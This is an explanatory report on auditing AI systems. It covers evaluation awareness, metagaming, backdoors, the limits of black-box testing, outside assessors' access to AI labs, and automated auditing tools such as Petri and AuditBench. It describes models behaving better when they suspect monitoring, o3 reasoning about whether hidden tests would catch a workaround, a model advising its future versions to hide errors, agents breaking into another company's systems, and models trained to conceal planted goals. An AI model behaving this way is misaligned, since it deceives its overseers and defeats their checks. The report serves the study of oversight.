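The airline's assistant might suspect a test because of the task, such as a request to help hide a safety report, or because of the environment, such as a booking tool that returns obviously fake names. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of cue in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They studied whether a model working as a research assistant at an AI company would sabotage safety research.

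The researchers adapted Petri, in which another model plays the user and invents the tools' results, to imitate Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They then summarised the tasks that the institute's staff had given to the real Claude Code and ran them in the imitation. Because the tasks were now much the same, a model could distinguish real from simulated conversations mainly by the environment. Given one of each, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 identified the simulated conversation 62% of the time. The other two Claude models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

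The sabotage scenarios used the same improved environment, but all three models still judged them more test-like than the staff's real use. Their reasoning often cited the high stakes and sensitive subjects. A better imitation of Claude Code would not remove those cues, because the auditor wants to know how the model behaves when the stakes are high.

Souly and colleagues argue that such cues need not spoil a result if the same tasks also occur in real use. If the airline's assistant also suspects a test in 80% of difficult conversations with real customers, the measured 1% is the correct forecast for those conversations. This argument doesn't help much with the sabotage scenarios, since people probably don't yet use the models for many such tasks.

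Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by these three models or by GPT-5. They acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

In Petri, the model that plays the user can rewind the conversation and try another approach, often after the target has refused or mentioned a test. Counting only the final attempt will miss many of these mentions, so Souly and colleagues also measured how often the target mentioned a test on any attempt and on average across all attempts.

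### Recognition without mention

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) includes results from a later round of tests by the institute. They show why an auditor should not treat fewer mentions as evidence of less recognition:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
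| Recognises a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests about a fifth as often as Opus 4.5, but recognised them more than three times as often when asked about a single conversation. If Opus 4.6 never misbehaved in a test it recognised, an auditor who measured a 1% failure rate would correct it to 1.02% if they used the mentions to estimate how often it recognised tests, and to 1.8% if they used the answers.

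Even the second correction may be wrong. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking a model afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test while responding to the original prompt. How often a model mentions being tested also depends on the tests. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5% to 36.3% of cases in the institute's earlier study, but in only 11.4% in this one.

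An auditor with white-box access can instead check the model's activations for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models using a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from a model's activations. The probe was built from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe distinguished real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7.

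The models rarely mentioned that they might be in a test. When they answered 1,000 questions from the honesty test three times each, an AI judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe's score for a question poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 at every layer, perhaps partly because there were so few mentions to predict. The real conversations and test questions also differed in subject and style, so the probe may have responded partly to those differences.

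To check such methods, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol "§" to its answer whenever it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in words. They tried three kinds of internal measurement, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

However, the symbol is an imperfect guide. Without special instructions, it appeared in 91% of answers to a general-knowledge exam but in none of the answers to StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence about recognising exam-like questions than about recognising safety tests.

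### Reasoning about who is watching

A model can behave differently under supervision without deciding whether it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied this in o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that the scenario doesn't mention. For example, when given a coding task it could not complete honestly, o3 reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

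Before any safety training, o3 went through a stage of training that aimed to improve its abilities. During that stage, the share of samples in which the model said a task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, but stayed at zero in tests of ability. Metagaming in general increased in both kinds of test. In some scenarios it increased even though the model's reasoning did not get longer, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation. More recent training runs have shown similar increases.

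A keyword search could easily miss this reasoning. During training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be judging it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this.

More metagaming did not always mean better behaviour. In one scenario, the model answered a survey about its wish for power and then gave a copy of its answers to a safety board. It reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Sometimes it correctly inferred that it was in a test but misjudged which behaviour would earn a reward.

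In a scenario where the model could falsify records, later training reduced metagaming from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. This result is harder to interpret because Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for better reasons or stopped mentioning the grading.

Making the test look like real use may therefore not be enough for the airline's auditor. If the assistant follows the refund rules because it expects the airline to check its conversations, it may pass even a perfectly realistic test and then behave differently where it expects no checks. The auditor can run the same requests twice, telling the assistant in its instructions first that the airline reviews every conversation, and then that the airline keeps no records.

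### Does awareness change behaviour?

Some experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models behave better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features related to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

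But weakening such a feature may also affect the model's behaviour directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, investigated this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They looked for individual neurons whose activity differed between sentences in which the model mentioned a test and the rest of its reasoning. They then fixed 5,000 of these neurons, each at its average activity in the rest of the reasoning. This nearly eliminated mentions of tests, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests.

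The disappearance of mentions of a test explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. Refusals fell even when the model had not mentioned a test. About half of the fall came from a part of the neurons' output that acts directly on refusal. An experimenter who changed these neurons and saw more harmful replies could therefore easily overestimate the effect of test awareness.

Donnelly and colleagues also cite research in which adding or removing statements of test awareness had at most a small effect on open models' answers, but in another experiment they cite, editing such statements in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. The effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour. Recognising a test without saying so could also affect a model's behaviour more than the statement does, so an auditor who deletes every mention of a test from the model's reasoning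 can't assume that it will then act as it would in real use.

### When an evaluator declined to give an assessment

Apollo Research faced this problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to a statement that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, it received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January 2026. Its preliminary tests found no extreme misalignment, but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and warned in the statement that its tests should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

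A clean test result can be very weak evidence of good behaviour if the model recognises tests. Suppose one model never misbehaves, while another misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes to be real and never in a test it recognises. If the second model recognises no tests, it has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 of them, so a clean result is about 170 times as likely from the first model as from the second. If it recognises 99% of tests, it has a 95% chance of passing all 100, and a clean result is only 1.05 times as likely from the first model.

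The UK AI Security Institute reported results for Opus 4.6 but warned that evaluation awareness complicated them. The model mentioned tests in only 2.3% of its interactions with the institute, while Apollo observed high levels of awareness. Auditors therefore have to measure awareness in their own tests rather than rely on a rate from someone else's.

### Measuring and reporting awareness

The auditor can begin by making the tasks and the environment more realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, for several open models, awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. For the airline, the auditor should base test requests on what customers have asked for, and use a booking tool with believable names, dates and errors. Removing instructions that encouraged models to reflect on their own thinking also eliminated awareness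 in that study. But if the airline's real instructions contain such a line, the auditor should keep it.

Auditors can also test a model on requests from real use. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on 9,000 randomly chosen requests that its staff had previously made to Claude Code, and found no sabotage. If the check would have caught every case, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the rate of sabotage for such requests. But everyday coding requests may give a model little reason to sabotage anything, so auditors still need high-stakes scenarios, even though models can recognise these as tests.

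Li and colleagues recommend reporting awareness next to safety test results. For the airline's assistant, the auditor could report how often it mentioned a test and how often it failed with and without such a mention. If the auditor also asks the assistant to identify tests, they should include real conversations, because an assistant that calls everything a test will appear to recognise every one. The report can give the measured 1% and the rates it would imply if the assistant had recognised half or 80% of the tests.

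## What can an auditor not infer without access to the inside of the system?

An auditor who sees only the airline assistant's replies may never learn whether it recognised a test, whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, or whether the assistant has a rare fault that no test has triggered. Seeing inside the system can answer some of these questions, but how much it helps depends on why the replies were not enough.

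### Three kinds of opacity

In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reaches its results. Its owner may keep it secret to protect a business or to stop people from gaming it. The person looking at it may lack the expertise to read it. Or the computation may be too large and too unlike human reasoning for an expert to follow, even with every number visible.

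Each reason calls for a different remedy. The airline can give the auditor the file containing the assistant's secret standing instructions. An auditor who can't read the code that connects the assistant to the booking system can hire someone who can. Neither step makes the model's weights easier to understand.

In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three things a person might know about a program: which procedure it follows, how its code carries out that procedure, and what happened when it ran on a particular machine with particular data. Knowing one doesn't guarantee knowing another. An auditor may know that the airline's assistant checks the refund rules before it replies, and may have read the code for this check. But if the rules database was offline during a storm and the assistant answered without it, the auditor would need a record from that day to learn why it promised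 a refund.

### Two assistants with the same answers

Suppose that the airline might be running either of two assistants, A and B. They give the same replies, with the same probabilities, to every message the auditor has tried. They differ on one six-character booking code, because B offers a full refund to anyone who mentions it. In symbols,

P(output | x, A) = P(output | x, B) for every tested message x

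P(output | x*, A) ≠ P(output | x*, B) for an untested message x*

Any set of test results is then equally likely from A and from B, so

odds of A against B after testing = odds before testing × 1

Further tests leave these odds unchanged unless one of them includes the code. There are 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, six-character codes made of letters and digits, so an auditor who tries a million at random has about a 0.05% chance of finding the right one. More generally, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) states that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

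Researchers call a hidden trigger of this kind a backdoor. The rule of three still gives an upper bound on how often ordinary customers will trigger it by accident, if the test messages are a random sample of theirs. The bound doesn't apply to someone who knows the code and puts it in every message.

The auditor could assume that the assistant treats all booking codes alike. Tests on 400 codes would then be informative about the other 2.2 billion, but the replies can't show that the assumption is true. The source code might show this. If a program replaces every booking code with the word "CODE" before the text reaches the model, the model can't treat one code differently from another. The auditor still has to assume that the airline runs the program as written, but that assumption is much narrower, and the airline's logs can help confirm it.

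In practice, auditors cannot avoid making broad assumptions about how behaviour generalises, and some of these assumptions turn out well. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation, and calls the question of how well measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations central to its research. In one comparison, it found that models respected warnings at different rates in tests than in real use, but those with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. An auditor could therefore be more confident using such a test to compare two models than to predict how often either will misbehave.

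### What each kind of access adds

Casper and his co-authors compared the methods available to auditors with different kinds of access. The table applies their categories to the airline's assistant.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A question it could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send messages and read replies | Does the assistant give in to distressed customers? |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close did it come to giving in? |
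| White-box | Also examine weights and activations, calculate attacks and retrain copies | Does it represent distress internally, and does that affect refunds? |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Did its training examples include exceptions for bereaved customers? |

Even a little internal information can save a lot of testing. Suppose the assistant refuses two requests, but its output probabilities show that its reply had a 0.01% chance of beginning with "Certainly" for the first request and an 8% chance for the second. An auditor who sees only the replies would have to send the first request about 10,000 times to expect a single "Certainly". With the probabilities, the auditor can tell immediately that the second request deserves more attention, although a reply that begins with "Certainly" may still end in a refusal.

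White-box access also lets auditors use gradients to search for attacks. A gradient shows how a small change in each number inside a model would affect its output, so an auditor can see which changes make the assistant more likely to make a forbidden promise. Words can't be changed by small amounts as numbers can, so researchers use gradients as a guide to which replacement words to try. This can produce strings of apparent nonsense that a human tester would never think of writing.

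Auditors without white-box access can get some of its benefits by computing attacks on an open model and trying them on a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models in 2023, were found this way. Their success weakens the case that auditors need white-box access to find attacks. But when such an attack fails, the auditor doesn't know whether the closed model is robust or just different from the open one.

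Researchers can also change the activations directly, without looking for a message that would produce the change. If no small change makes the assistant promise a forbidden refund, the auditor has stronger evidence of safety than testing messages alone would give. If some small change does, the result is harder to interpret, because it may be that no customer's message could put the model in that state.

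Auditors can also use white-box access to look for evidence that a failure can't happen. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. If nothing in its activations distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, it could not treat them differently. The same reasoning applies to distressed and calm customers, but a capable language model's activations almost certainly do distinguish them, and finding that distinction doesn't show that it affects refunds. If a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form that the probe can't read. Internal measurements can also detect a change without showing whether it is harmful, as in Kaplan's drift study.

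Retraining can expose abilities that safety training has only suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a few new examples brought harmful behaviour back. This matters for a model whose weights anyone can download or whose developer lets customers retrain it, but less for the airline's assistant, unless somebody steals the weights.

Outside-the-box access often saves the most guesswork. An auditor who saw training examples in which bereaved customers were granted exceptions would have the refund hypothesis on the first day, and would know where the behaviour came from. The auditor can also use the developer's test results to find areas that nobody has examined. Data can contain problems that no one was looking for, such as the hateful and child-abuse material that researchers found in widely used image datasets after others had missed it.

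Casper and colleagues base their argument on a review of what each method can do. They did not measure how many more faults auditors find with each kind of access. To test the argument, researchers need to give different auditors different access to the same model. Three of the 21 authors worked for Apollo Research, which carries out such audits.

### Four teams and a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers led by Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about faults in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these faults. It also began to exploit others that were only described in the documents, as one would expect if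 it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

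The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the chance that it would be the black-box team was one in four. At 95% confidence, the three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and the single failure with a rate as high as 95%. The teams may also have differed in skill.

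The same three teams received both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show which part of the wider access mattered. The data included documents describing the reward models' faults, so a team could find strong clues by searching the text. If a model picked up an unwanted aim during ordinary training, its data might not contain such obvious clues. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people with enough access can discover a hidden objective, but weak evidence of how much access they need.

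### Layers between the model and the customer

The teams examined a single model, but the airline's customers use a system that several companies may have assembled. One company trains the model and another hosts it. A software firm adds instructions, filters and document search, and the airline connects its booking records. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that these components can change one another's effects, and that usually nobody can observe all of them.

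One hypothetical example is a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. Another company's service reads all this and classifies it as a mental health crisis. The system then gives the model a crisis plan, the model writes a reply that follows it, and the employer receives a formal report. An auditor who typed the same sentence into the model alone would probably see only a sympathetic answer.

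Hidden layers also create practical versions of the two-assistants problem. Suppose that a model makes forbidden promises in response to 2% of difficult messages, and a filter stops 95% of those promises. Customers see them in 0.1% of cases. A better model that makes such promises only 0.1% of the time, with no filter, would give them the same experience:

| Per 10,000 difficult messages | Weak model with filter | Better model without filter |
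|---|---|---|
| Forbidden promises the model writes | 200 | 10 |
| Promises the filter stops | 190 | 0 |
| Promises customers see | 10 | 10 |

If the filter works only in English, the weak model will make 20 times as many forbidden promises as the better one to customers who write in Polish. An auditor who has tested only English messages can't predict this from the replies, but could see it in a log of what the filter blocked.

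Routing, in which a program chooses between several models for each message, can look like a change in the models. Suppose a small model fails on 1% of messages and a large one on 0.1%. If the small model receives a tenth of the messages, the overall failure rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.19%. If the hosting company sends it half of them to save money, the rate rises to 0.55%, although neither model has changed. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues could see that GPT-4o behaved differently in the API and the chat interface, but not which layer caused the difference.

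The layers around the model affect behaviour even more when the system is an agent. OpenAI calls the setup that lets a model act a "harness", and acknowledges that it can change how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Neumann and Singh add that an agent may choose its own tools as it works, so two runs of the same task can involve different components.

Even expert outsiders may be unable to properly test the final version of a system before its release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a way around a system's safeguards that works for many different requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its outside testers had found no serious way around the final safeguards. But the institute could not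 properly test the final configuration. Its finding applied to an earlier one, so anyone who wanted to predict how the released system would behave had to rely on OpenAI's account.

Open weights solve only part of this problem, because the airline could use a model that anyone can download and still keep its instructions, filters and routing rules secret. Neumann and Singh recommend tracing data through each component. For the airline, this could mean recording the model version, instructions, retrieved documents and filter decisions for every conversation. Neumann and Singh rely on constructed examples and earlier research, and they don't measure how often interactions between components cause harm. But such records would help an auditor even if harmful interactions turned out to be rare, because they show which component to examine after any failure.

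### Why developers limit access

More access creates risks for the developer and sometimes for the public. Someone who steals a model's weights can use it without its filters, and a rival can use details of a developer's training methods. Neumann and Singh note that publishing safety instructions could help people write attacks tailored to those instructions.

Casper and colleagues think developers can reduce the risk of leaks to a level comparable with existing practices. Auditors could run white-box methods on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, which they call "de facto white-box" access. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. For full access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality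 agreements and conflict-of-interest rules already govern financial auditors.

These safeguards are hard to design because auditors may be able to work out withheld weights from other numbers that depend on them. For example, if an auditor learns that an activation is 2 and that its product with a hidden weight is 6, the weight must be 3. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests, with a process for settling disputes.

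Developers also have self-interested reasons for keeping auditors out, since a thorough audit may reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose the company to embarrassment or lawsuits. An outsider often can't tell whether a company refused a request to protect the public or itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends matching the depth of an outside assessment to the model, its use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. This is sensible, but a developer that judges the risk itself can use the recommendation to justify giving very little access.

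### Assessors inside OpenAI

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2024, outside audits of leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, used black-box access and limited documents such as model summaries. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some outside assessors much more.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot that OpenAI ran between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive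 information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). What each organisation receives depends on its task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces many of the terms.

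Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that models do not show it in demanding tests, that models have not attempted it in OpenAI's internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Tests of a finished model could directly support only the second claim. Apollo needs records to assess the other three. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that these will include relevant code and datasets, and results from training runs with the available reasoning and rewards.

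Such records could help with the problem that stopped Apollo from assessing Claude Opus 4.6, which often said that it was being tested. If OpenAI's training repeatedly rewarded a model for hiding mistakes, that is a warning sign whether or not the model recognises tests. A lack of such rewards would be less informative, because the model trained on insecure code became malicious in general although nobody had rewarded it for that. Records can also contain behaviour that users would never see. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol had begun to leave instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors from users.

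METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can examine checkpoints, samples of the model's work and monitoring records, and choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. The agreement covers only that run, so METR will need further evidence before it can apply its findings to the next one. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further negotiation.

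Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to selected models, test results and staff. This should help outsiders decide how much to trust OpenAI's published scores, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI intend to continue the work for about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training and help to correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and is closer to technical help than to an independent audit.

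### Objections and OpenAI's reply

Critics object that these terms let assessors see much less than an employee can. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the tasks are very narrow, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says staff help assessors find their blind spots. The objection is serious because an assessor can ask for a document only after learning that it exists.

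OpenAI must approve each employee Apollo's team interviews. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can't publish what it learns in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the terms would make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly.

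A footnote in OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism by acknowledging that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view from October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and, in many cases, approves the members of their teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives readers a reason to check the article's conclusions but doesn't affect the published terms. The blogger thezvi, who welcomes the programme as a first step, points out that none of the assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

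OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says that assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. A spokesperson adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. Ahmad's point is reasonable for a question chosen in advance, such as whether training rewarded deception, but it does not address Von Arx's concern about problems that nobody has yet thought to put in the agreement.

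### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic had announced its own programme, with fewer restrictions, on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The table compares METR's terms with Apollo's at OpenAI.

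| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agreed claims about particular models and periods | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Staff | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague |
| What the company may withhold | Information that is technically infeasible to provide, a security risk or protected intellectual property | Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture |
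| Publication | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Anthropic has no veto, but may remove information in narrow categories set in advance |
| What assessors may say about removals | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they were justified, without revealing the content |

Readers of either report may therefore see a conclusion without all the evidence for it. They can still learn from how an assessor describes what was left out. For example, if METR says a removal was unjustified, readers should trust the published version less, even though they can't see what is missing.

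Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it withholds architecture details because assessors may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR's other researchers can't see the team's work.

METR is so far the only organisation with this much access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower levels. Organisations at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. A reader who sees only that "an outside organisation tested the model" can't tell which level of access it had, so an assessment should state what its authors could examine and who could stop them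 from publishing.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says the six would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

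Assessors can miss a serious problem in a training run's records because they have time to read only a small share of them. Suppose a run leaves a million records, and six assessors each read 50 a day for 80 working days, for a total of 24,000, or 2.4%. If 20 of the million reveal a serious problem and the assessors choose records at random, they have only about a 38% chance of reading at least one of the 20. Their chances are much better if an employee or an internal message points them to the right records, or if software can search the rest. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

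## How much can AI auditors find out, and can people rely on their reports?

AI can do much of the work of testing a system, as well as reading its records. A person might hold a few dozen long conversations with the airline's assistant in a day. An AI auditor, a model set up to probe another model, can hold thousands, and a second model can score them all. The airline's own auditor then has to predict the assistant's behaviour from conversations she neither held nor scored herself.

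### How an automated audit works

Petri, the free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, divides the work between several models. In outline, Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes five steps:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario and of the behaviour to look for.
2. An auditor model builds the scenario. It writes the target's instructions and the user's messages, and makes up whatever the target's tools return.
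3. The target responds, and the auditor decides how to continue. It can also go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. A judge model picks out important passages from the transcript, then scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deceiving the user.
5. The person reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the seed instructions.

For the airline, a seed instruction might describe a customer whose father has died and who wants a refund for a non-refundable ticket. The auditor model would invent the customer's name, the booking and the booking system's reply.

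Petri makes tests faster to build. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test of how much models rely on their written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has now handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people will see the results as neutral.

People still supply most of the ideas. While reading Petri's transcripts, the researchers noticed that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes reported its fictional employer to outsiders. They proposed four factors that might explain this and tested them on several models. Models reported wrongdoing more often when they worked independently and when the company's leaders were involved. But the models sometimes also reported a company for pouring clean water into the ocean. The documents described this as safe,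 but they appeared alongside messages about keeping it "under wraps". The models seem to react partly to a story that resembles a cover-up, though someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that they react to harm.

A low score can also mean that the auditor did its job badly. Early versions of Petri's auditor gave up after one refusal, or pressed so hard that the target's behaviour revealed little about what it would do unprompted. In some whistleblowing tests, the auditor asked whether any authorities should know, so the tests no longer showed whether the target would act without a hint. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused its role with the target's about 10% of the time and made at least one faulty tool call in about 30% of transcripts.

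Average scores also depend on the choice of scenarios. Suppose the airline's assistant scores 10 in every refund scenario and 1 in every other. Its average is 1.9 if 10 of 100 scenarios involve refunds, and 5.5 if 50 do. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) calls the share of scenarios that could bring out a given behaviour "largely arbitrary", and recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

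### Looking for behaviours that researchers planted

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 model organisms to measure how much an AI auditor misses. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, trained to have one of 14 behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, appear only in certain contexts.

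Each behaviour has four versions, because the researchers planted it in two ways and trained the models to hide it in two ways. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it, and half from conversations that demonstrate it. To teach the models not to confess, the researchers trained some of them on evasive answers alone. For the others, they also penalised confessions, which worked better.

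The AI auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could chat with the target in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model, which knew the answer, checked whether any guess was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each target with each set-up, or 896 times per set-up.

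| What the auditor had | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three other ways to prompt the target | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The extra ways of prompting were no better than plain chat when the auditor had to think of the prompts itself, but the best of them reached 58.0% when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts.

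Tools that read or change the target's activations gave mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made hardly any difference on the matching models that had learned from demonstrations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by three to four percentage points on both groups. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they made a large difference on one model that opposed AI regulation. The auditor discovered this opposition in one of 16 runs with plain chat and in eight with features from a sparse autoencoder. Two of the tools with a helper model, which need no access to activations, each reached 15.

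Most of the gains disappeared on harder targets. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, whichever way the researchers had trained them not to confess. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than plain chat. The best tool probably suits the kind of text that the document-trained models learned from. An auditor who had tested it only on those models would greatly overestimate how well it works on others. Nobody knows which group better resembles a model that picked up a fault in ordinary training.

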